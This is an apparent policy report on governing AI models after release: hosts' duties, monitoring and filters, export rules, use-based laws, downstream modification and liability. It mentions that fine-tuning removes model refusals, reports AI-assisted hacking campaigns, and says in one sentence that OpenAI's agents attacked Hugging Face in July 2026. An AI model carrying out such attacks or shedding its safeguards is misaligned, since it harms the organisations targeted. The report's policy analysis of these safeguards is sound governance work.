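(1 × 10^12) × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 GB

A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB. Both figures are for the weights alone, and keeping track of a conversation takes some more memory. A good home graphics card has 24 or 32 GB, which is enough for the smaller model. The larger one would fill seven Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, so its weights need 1,400 GB, or 18 such chips.

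Most users of the largest models rent access, so duties on hosts can cover their use, but not that of someone who runs a 30-billion-parameter model at home. The two altered Llama models that the CopyCop network probably used would need only about 4 GB each, and a fraud ring could translate its messages with a similar model. As small models improve, more kinds of misuse will be possible without a host.

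Users can run even the largest models on computers they own instead of renting. Ordinary computer memory is slower than the memory on AI chips but much cheaper, and many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses 32 billion of them, stored at four bits each. The computer has to read 16 GB for every token, so if its memory delivers 100 GB a second, the model writes about six tokens a second. That is fast enough to chat with one victim, but a hacking agent that had to write a million tokens would take nearly two days, which makes this a poor way to attack hundreds of companies at once.

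Home users also have to get the weights from somewhere. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point" for people who run models locally. The site stores model files and helps convert them into usable formats, and popular programs can load models directly from it. Rules for repositories could therefore affect home users, but only until they have the file or find another copy.

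### What the law could require of a host

| Duty | What the host has to know | Main cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Legal names, and who controls a company | Nobody can use a model anonymously, and thieves may steal the identity records |
| Keep logs | Which account sent which request, and when | Stored prompts may contain medical, legal or business secrets |
| Monitor for abuse | The content of requests, or at least patterns of use | Software reads everyone's prompts, and staff read some of them |
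| Keep safeguards on | Which model is running and what its filters block | Filters read every prompt, though they need not store it |
| Report incidents | That something serious happened, and which account was involved | The government receives customers' data |
| Cut off users | Who broke the rules, and whether a new account belongs to the same person | Shared blacklists can follow an innocent person from host to host |
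| Refuse unapproved models | Exactly which weights a customer is running | On rented machines, the host has to inspect private files |

Hosts already have to bill their customers, but a payment card and an email address prove much less about identity than what a bank would ask for. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what four large providers offered in May 2026 and found that all of them could link requests to accounts, which it distinguishes from a full know-your-customer (KYC) check. Anthropic, for instance, collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances. Identity checks also cover only the direct customer. If a marketing company builds a product on a hosted model, the host knows the marketing company but may know nothing about the thousands of people using the product.

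Hosts may delete their logs before investigators need them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can apply to have their content left out. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 under special terms for some of the most capable models. If a company discovered a break-in after four months, the logs from that time would already be deleted under any of these terms. A law could require hosts to keep, for a year, a record of which account used which model and when, but let them delete the text much sooner. Investigators could then connect an attack to a customer without the host storing a year of everybody's conversations.

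Monitoring has a harder problem, which is that serious misuse is rare. Suppose that an inference provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are about making a pathogen. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag

0.99 × 100 + 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 99 + 10,000

conversations, fewer than 1% of them dangerous. Staff would spend their days reading the private conversations of innocent people.

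*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests software that keeps and inspects a log only when a very precise filter indicates a particular kind of misuse. If the filter wrongly flagged one conversation in a million, there would be about ten false alarms a day, but a filter that strict would probably miss more real cases. This may work for pathogens, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for the whole procedure. It would not work well for fraud, because most messages look ordinary.

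A cloud company that rents out bare machines would have to monitor differently. It can look for unusual patterns in how much computing a customer uses, but a hacking campaign may look like a drug company's overnight calculations. To check the content without exposing it, the company might need better forms of confidential computing, in which hardware hides data even from the machine's owner. The same paper doubts that monitoring at the required scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with such techniques.

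An inference provider can contribute most by keeping safeguards on. Fine-tuning can remove a model's own refusals, but Ansari finds that controls outside the model, such as a filter on the host's servers, can persist. A host could therefore run GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, behind a filter that blocks them. The filter would also hinder defenders, as closed models did when they refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack. Hosts could exempt security teams, but would first have to verify who they are.

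Incident reports depend on what the host notices. An inference provider may see an attack in progress, but often only the victim knows that it succeeded, and the victim usually doesn't know which host the attacker used. A reporting duty could require the host to report serious attempts it detects and to search its records when the police supply a time or an internet address. Under SB 53, California gets its incident reports from developers. Reports from American hosts would also give the state information about models whose developers are in Beijing.

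A host can cut off an account in seconds, and two of the three providers that Ansari studied most closely sell a way to suspend a running deployment. A banned user can then open another account or move to another host. Identity checks make both harder, especially if hosts share the names of banned users. But if they share names, a false accusation could shut a business out of every large provider at once, so a fair rule would require notice and an appeal, except for emergency suspensions.

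An inference provider that chooses which models to offer can easily refuse unapproved ones. A company that rents out machines must first identify the model a customer is running. It could compare the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hashes of banned models, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Allowing only models on an approved list would close this gap, but it would also block every business that had fine-tuned an approved model for its own use.

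Confidential computing may eventually offer a less intrusive check. A sealed part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, can prove to an outsider which model it is running without revealing the prompts. Ansari estimates that such checks are about two or three years away. The hardware is already on sale, but none of the four providers had built the proof into its model service.

### Twenty mechanisms and who could defeat them

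Ansari rates 20 ways to govern models while they are running. Six monitor use, seven verify records or claims, and seven enforce limits. Each gets one of four ratings. The best, "currently deployable", means at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" means two to three years of further work, "requires R&D" means five to ten, and "speculative" mechanisms exist only as ideas.

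Fifteen of the 20 measures got the top rating, including account identification, output filters, rate limits and off-switches. Two were near-term, two required research and one was speculative. Ansari based the ratings on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and, in less depth, Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

A high rating means only that a mechanism's parts exist. Every large provider can log requests, for example, but an outside inspector may not be able to prove the logs complete. Ansari therefore also checked each mechanism against 12 kinds of opponent, combining three levels of ability with four roles: developer, deployer (here including the host), user, and someone who modifies the model. Output filtering was adequate against two of the 12, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five.

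No mechanism was adequate against a state-level operator. The host keeps the records and runs the filters, so a government that controls the host can falsify the logs and switch the filters off. Duties on hosts work when the host is honest and the user is not especially skilled, as when an ordinary fraud ring uses a model hosted by Amazon. An intelligence agency with its own data centre is much less likely to meet those conditions.

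The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. Seven items are too few for either figure to mean much. The broad result is more reliable than the score for any single mechanism, because anyone can check in the providers' documents that they sell filters and rate limits.

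### Rules and proposals so far

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule on remote access | A licence for advanced chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| China's screening of public AI services | Developers must submit a model to the regulator before offering it to the public | In force |
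| Rep. Michael Lawler's remote-access bill | Export controls would cover renting computing power as well as shipping chips | Passed the House |
| US Commerce Department's KYC rule | Cloud companies would identify foreign customers and report some training runs | Proposed in January 2024, still not enacted in March 2025 |
| White House order on hosting Chinese models | American hosts would guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Considered in 2025 and dropped |

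The idea of know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing comes from banking, where laws against money laundering make banks verify their customers. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should require the same of companies that supply computing for advanced AI development. As Ansari summarises it, they saw access to cloud computing as a chokepoint much like access to the banking system. Heim and others later argued that such companies could also keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules.

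The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal applied to American companies that rent out computing ("infrastructure as a service") and to their foreign resellers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, providers would have to run a customer identification programme and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. The department could also restrict access for certain foreign people or places.

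According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the department's proposal would have required a provider to report a training run if it knew of the run or was aware of a high probability of one, and wilful blindness would have been no excuse. The proposal also covered much besides AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that its definition of infrastructure included proxy services and domain name resolution, which turns web addresses into numbers.

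BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the plan by pointing out that other industries already have similar requirements. Critics replied that the plan would conflict with privacy rules. It would also affect customers who aren't foreign, since a provider has to check every customer to find out which ones are.

The proposal also only partly addresses today's problem. A gang that rents chips to run Kimi is not training a model, so the reporting duty would not apply, although the identity check might.

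*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order that the training reports were based on. The identification programme stems from an earlier order, issued in the last days of Trump's first term.

The November 2026 rule is narrower and has a different purpose. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting American chips in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or another listed country, or have a parent company there. Overseas data centres that serve such companies must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block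 China from indirect access* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. One H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is over 40 times the 18 chips needed to hold Kimi K3. The rule is designed for Chinese companies that need large-scale computing, and a criminal gang would rarely rent enough chips to come near the threshold. The rule also depends on who the customer is, not which model the customer runs, so an American company that hosts Kimi for American customers is unaffected. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's own computing infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread.

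The order on Chinese models that the White House dropped, as Axios reported, would have applied to this kind of hosting. The officials behind it seem to have worried mainly about danger to customers, such as hidden backdoors. The order would not necessarily have made a host liable when a customer used the model to attack someone else.

Requiring hosts to guarantee security would be close to a ban, since no careful company can promise that software is safe. Liability for failing to take listed precautions, such as checking identities and running filters, would be easier to insure and would leave hosts some reason to offer cheap open models. How courts should divide the cost of harm among hosts, developers and users is a larger question for liability law.

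### How attackers obtain models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which gives some evidence of what duties on companies that host and run models would cover. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers were using software designed for authorised security tests, which directs a model through an attack step by step. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

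How much host duties would help depends heavily on whether the attackers who use open models buy access from an inference provider, rent bare chips or own the machine. The NCSC's finding, as Martin reports it, does not include the number of attackers in each group.

Illegal resellers are a better target. They sell access to a legitimate service, so a host still serves the requests. A reseller's account will often look odd, with hundreds of unrelated people writing in several languages through what is supposed to be one small business. Identity checks would make it harder to open such accounts in bulk. They would help less if the reseller had stolen another customer's access key, because the host would have checked that customer's identity rather than the reseller's. In that case, the useful duties are to watch for sudden changes in use and cancel the key quickly.

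Stricter checks may also drive attackers away from the services that can detect them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that Anthropic's reports on misuse cover only its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Switching to open models would lose them little capability, since the best ones trail closed models at hacking by only about four to seven months.

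The NCSC's advice suggests focusing on the security of potential targets rather than on hosts. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agency said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least for now. Installing updates makes a hospital safer whatever route attackers use, whereas passport checks by cloud companies help only against attackers who use those companies. But many organisations have neglected basic security for years, and duties on hosts would reduce the number of attacks on them until they improve.

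### Banning hosts from running unapproved models

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that safety tests have no force unless a model that fails them becomes illegal, and that this should include open models. He says the government could enforce such a ban through the companies that host and run models, because people have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of them. This is his reply to the usual objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies because everyone else would download the weights.

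He compares the objection to the saying that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, since nobody can copy a gun for free. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, is closer. Piracy has survived decades of prohibition, but the law did push it out of ordinary businesses and off the large platforms. A ban on hosting could probably do the same to a dangerous model, though people willing to look for it and run it themselves could still get it.

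MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach hosts abroad, and looks to cooperation with China to fill the gap. Moonshot sells access to Kimi through its own service, and a company in a third country can offer any model whose weights are public. The November chip rule gives Washington some influence over foreign data centres, but only over large ones and only because of whom they serve. China already screens models before their developers offer them to the public. But according to Just Security, the developer has to show that the model passes strict controls on information content, which is different from showing that it refuses to help hackers.

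A ban also needs someone to decide which models to approve. The White House framework of August 2026 does not do this for open models. It relies on voluntary cooperation from developers, and one lobbyist told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying partly on bans in public procurement.

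Another article in Just Security proposes a softer approach, in which the federal standards agency NIST would publish voluntary tests. Cloud companies would first adopt them to satisfy their larger customers and those customers' auditors, and the government could later require them in its contracts. This is how a NIST guide to protecting sensitive information became a condition of defence contracts. This approach would avoid a sudden ban, but the least scrupulous hosts would be the last to join.

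The best reply to all these gaps is that a rule does not have to stop every attacker to be worthwhile. It can raise the cost. An attack makes money on average if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success brings in and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds and brings in $5,000, so that the average attempt earns $5. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and at that price the attacker profits. At ten times the price the attacker loses almost $7 on every attempt. The NCSC thinks low costs are part of what lets attackers work at such scale, so even a modest increase could remove some of the least profitable attacks.

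Identity checks and hosting bans might not raise attackers' costs tenfold, and an attacker running a small model at home would pay for little more than electricity. The increase also has to be weighed against the expense and loss of privacy for honest customers, who are the great majority. Checks that apply only above a certain volume of use would spare most honest customers but still affect anyone using a host to attack thousands of targets.

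Once a model's weights are public, a ban on hosting it adds little protection against someone trying to make a pathogen. That person needs only a few good answers and can wait two days for a slow computer to generate them, so the volume of use doesn't indicate the danger.

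## Rules for businesses that adapt models or use them for particular purposes

Much of the harm that AI can do involves no attacker. An employer may reject a good applicant because a model gave them a bad score, or a hospital may act on a model's bad advice, and neither the model's developer nor its host is likely to find out. A legislature can regulate the employer or the hospital directly, whatever model they use.

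### The case for regulating uses

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The malicious part of a phishing email, for example, is usually the web page it links to, which the model is never shown. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

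Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would still test models, mainly to warn defenders what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds a powerful hacking tool out of its own model may have to admit that it cannot prevent such misuse.

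Regulating uses also lets governments rely on agencies that already know a sector. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which governs how AI tools handle patient data even though Congress passed it long before such tools were common. A May 2026 article in Fortune adds that nobody testing a model before release can predict what it will do with a tool that does not exist yet. The article argues instead for continuous checks on AI systems in use, much as governments supervise drivers and doctors.

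A third argument for regulating use is that it leaves researchers free to build and publish what they like. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, points out that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", a 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, argues for this approach on more practical grounds. According to AI-Radar's summary, licences and limits on open weights burden the companies that comply, while copies of released models spread at almost no cost, so duties should grow with the risk of the use.

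The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake product reviews shows how such rules can work. It penalises businesses that buy or sell fake reviews, whether a person or a model wrote them. No developer could train a model to recognise which of its users had bought the product they were reviewing.

These arguments are strongest for ordinary tasks that become harmful only in certain settings. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse and think their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or workplace, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. The two positions are fairly close, given the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

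### Which rules apply in December 2026

Use-based rules have been easier to pass than to put into effect. The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will follow in 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their supervision in time.

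The same amendment banned one group of uses much sooner. Since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, EU law has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies may not sell a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A business using an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such images. A rule about a single use can therefore require a developer to add safeguards.

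Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required businesses using such systems to have risk-management programmes, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and then replaced the law in May, before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it.

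Texas also passed a narrower law than first proposed. HB 1709, introduced in December 2024, would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature instead passed HB 149 in 2025, which mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging people to hurt themselves.

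| Law | Main rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain sexual images | No selling or using AI for this purpose; safeguards where such output is foreseeable | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management | Repealed before it took effect |
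| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations, human review | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas's HB 1709 | Reasonable care against discrimination | Never passed |
| Texas's HB 149 | No AI intended for listed harms | In force since January 2026 |

### An employer that screens job applicants

Suppose a company in Denver advertises a job in February 2027, when Colorado's new law is in force, and receives 400 applications. It screens them with a tool that a software vendor built on a frontier model. The tool scores every application, and a recruiter interviews the top 20 applicants.

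Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* treats the vendor as the tool's developer and the employer as its deployer. The vendor must tell the employer what the tool is for, when not to use it, and how a person should review its results. It must also describe the kinds of data used in training, as far as it knows them, and warn the employer of updates likely to change the scores.

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played, and how to find out which tool it was and where the personal data came from. A rejected applicant can correct false data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence, such as the application,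 rather than simply accept the score.

The tool contributed to at least 380 rejections. If one in ten of those applicants asks for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes, the company will spend

38 × 15 minutes = 9.5 hours

on them. That is tolerable for one vacancy, but a company that fills a hundred such jobs a year would need about half of a full-time employee. It might then argue that so many reviews are not commercially reasonable.

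Colorado's law does not require anyone to check whether the tool favours men over women. Laws against discrimination still apply, and a court would divide the fault between the vendor and the employer. But an applicant who sees only her own rejection will struggle to notice a pattern across 400 people.

The company that trained the underlying model probably owes nothing under this law, unless it marketed the model for hiring or knew that the vendor was building it into a hiring tool. The law also excludes general chatbots if nobody intends them for important decisions about people and their terms of use forbid that use. If the employer pasted the applications into such a chatbot, it would probably still owe applicants their notices, because it intended to use the chatbot for hiring. But the chatbot's developer would not have to give the employer the documents that a vendor must supply.

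In the EU, the vendor will have heavier duties from December 2027. It will have to manage the tool's risks, document how the tool works, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the legal requirements before selling it. The employer will have to follow the vendor's instructions, tell workers and applicants about the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs and assign someone to oversee it. Wang (2026) points out in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that employers can organise their own staff for this as they see fit. An employer can hardly test for racial bias without data on applicants' ethnicity, and the amended act lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data of this kind when strictly necessary to detect bias.

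Using a general chatbot would be riskier for a European employer. The employer would become the provider by giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its maker never intended, and would take on the duties that the vendor had in the first version. The chatbot's maker would normally have to give the employer information to help it comply, but Steptoe notes that it need not if it expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Few employers could meet a provider's duties without that help, so careful ones will buy a dedicated tool.

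In Texas, the state would have to prove that the vendor or employer intended to discriminate. Unequal results alone would not be enough. This requirement spares honest companies much of the paperwork, but it does little about the most likely problem, a tool that is unfair by accident.

### Paperwork, hidden models and missing categories

Regulating AI by use often means regulating far more of the economy than regulating frontier developers does, though it may sound friendlier to business. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that a law on frontier developers covers a handful of companies, while a law on hiring tools covers almost anyone who hires. Critics of Colorado's 2024 act complained about its broad scope, its cost to businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). Even the narrower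 law that replaced it defines automated decision-making so broadly that legislators had to exclude calculators and spell-checkers by name.

Colorado's legislature appropriated only $46,190 to check all these businesses in the law's first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Employers that don't write the notices run little risk of being caught, though conscientious ones will probably still write them.

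The law avoids some duplication. A lender does not have to send a second set of notices if the ones it already sends under federal credit law cover the same matters. Medical devices that the federal drug regulator oversees are largely exempt, as are hospitals except when they act as employers. These exemptions make the law cheaper to follow, but they work only if the older rules deal adequately with AI.

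A deployer also cannot look inside the model. The Denver employer relies on the vendor's documents, and the vendor may know little about how the frontier model was trained. The employer's 400 applicants may be too few to detect a modest bias, but a vendor with hundreds of clients could look for one across all of them. This is a good reason to place testing duties on the vendor and leave notices and human review to the employer.

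Wang makes the best case for giving deployers the final decision on important actions, such as changing a live computer system or sending out confidential data. The deployer knows its contracts, its customers and the local law, and it bears the consequences of a mistake. Wang also promotes his own system for recording such approvals, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But the power to stop an action helps only if the deployer can tell that something is wrong. Wang accepts that developers and regulators should still control the release of models with dangerous capabilities.

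Some dangers don't fit any category of use, such as hiring, lending or medicine. OpenAI's agents were not being used for any of these when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development, which is partly why they would regulate the company that develops the models instead. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that regulating the uses of a system like ChatGPT one at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the most extreme risks.

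The EU covers these risks with separate duties for general-purpose models, which apply whatever a customer does with the model. Colorado has no equivalent, so its residents depend on other states' laws and any federal law Congress may pass.

### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it

The vendor in the hiring case adapted a model as well as using it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what the law should require of such companies. Downstream developers' changes can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards. A downstream developer may not know enough about the original model to judge the risk, and the original developer cannot foresee every change.

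Williams and her colleagues consider three policies. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test modified models for new dangerous abilities. It could require the original developer to restrict risky modifications. Or it could pass no new rules, and instead publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing tort law applies. They recommend issuing guidance now and placing some duties on original developers. They would reserve direct rules for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

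This order makes sense for closed models, because a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's training data and test the result. It makes less sense for downloaded weights, where direct rules on whoever modifies the model may be the only ones left. Such rules are hard to enforce against someone who rents a computer under a false name.

The European Commission has a numerical test for deciding when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under guidelines from July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The company's duties are then limited to its modification. For the example model from earlier in this report, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is

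(1/3) × 1.8 × 10^25 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

At the prices used before, that much computing costs about $8 million. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Fine-tuning the same 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would use

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^7) = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

which is a millionth of the threshold and would cost less than $10. The test therefore picks out companies that have in effect trained a new model, and it leaves small businesses alone. It also leaves alone anyone who strips out a model's safeguards. Adding tools to a model need not involve any training, so a company could build a very capable hacking agent without coming near the line.

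Courts and regulators may also have trouble telling a change to the model from a change to the product around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 official and policy documents and found that most definitions blur the two. They propose defining the model as the trained weights and their architecture, and the system as the model plus everything added to it, such as an interface or a filter. In a Chinese case they discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible because parts of their own system had led the model to generate it.

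### How a weak rule downstream can lower safety

If a legislature regulates only the downstream firm, the original developer may do less to make its model safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between a developer of a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts it.

A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both players, the developer and the firm that adapts its model. The players then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it. The firm sees the result and decides whether to make it safer still or to abandon the product. If the firm abandons it, both earn nothing. Otherwise the product goes on sale, and the safer it is, the more money it brings in.

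In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Let d be the level the developer reaches, f the final level after the firm's work, and s the developer's share of the revenue. With the paper's cost and revenue figures all set to 1, the pay-offs are

developer's profit = s × f − d^2

firm's profit = (1 − s) × f − (f − d)^2

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

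Suppose the developer and the firm split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.50, and each earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25^2 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the firm to reach a safety level of at least 0.40, which is below the 0.50 the product already achieves. If the developer stops investing in safety, the firm has to supply the whole 0.40 itself. The firm spends 0.16 and receives 0.20, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.20 without spending anything, compared with 0.1875 if it carries on as before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls to 0.40.

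The same formulas give the results of other rules, again with an equal split.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any minimum for the firm between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety in this example. A lower minimum has no effect, and one of 0.50 or more cannot lower safety, because the firm has to meet it. A strict rule for the firm alone produces a safe product, but the developer takes all the profit. With rules for both, each earns more than it would without regulation, because each wants the other to invest more and the rules require both to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

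The fall in safety can be small. In the paper's worked example, where the players also bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum will reduce safety whenever both players get a share of the revenue. They also solved almost 50,000 versions of a game in which the players invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect from minimums set just below the unregulated level.

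The result depends heavily on the firm being able to make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A firm could plausibly add some safeguards itself, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers. It is much less likely to be able to correct dangerous knowledge or a tendency to deceive, which it may be unable to detect, let alone remove. If the developer neglected those problems, the firm would have a product it could not lawfully sell.

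The game also has only one developer. In a real market, the firm could switch to a rival whose model needed less work, so a developer that cut back on safety could lose business. A developer with customers in hundreds of sectors would also have little reason to make its model less safe in response to a new rule in one of them. In an example with three firms, though, a minimum safety standard that applied only to the firms still lowered safety for two of them.

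Finally, the game assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, so the developer invests in safety even without a law. Employers choosing a screening tool may care more about price and speed than safety, since rejected applicants suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. If buyers pay nothing extra for safety, the developer has little safety investment to withdraw, so even a weak rule for the firm is likely to help.

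## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Someone injured by an AI system usually has to sue to recover her losses. American and European courts mostly apply rules developed for cases involving cars, drugs and careless professionals, and legislators disagree about how much to change them for AI.

### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that it was foreseeable enough to hold the defendant responsible.

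American judges sometimes define reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the harm, and P is how much the precaution would reduce the chance of that harm.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for cracked walls next door even if it took every precaution, though the neighbour still has to prove that the blast caused the cracks. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, which traditionally includes nothing like training or running a model.

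Product liability applies to companies that sell defective products. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the seller, and that the defect injured her or damaged property other than the product itself. The defect can be a fault in one item, a bad design or a missing warning. Lawyers call this liability strict because the claimant does not have to prove that the seller was careless. For a bad design, however, many American states require her to show that a safer practical design existed, which comes close to proving carelessness.

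Someone suing under product liability also has to show that what harmed her was a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. Chatbot companies can argue that the same reasoning applies to bad advice from a model.

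### One wrong answer and four defendants

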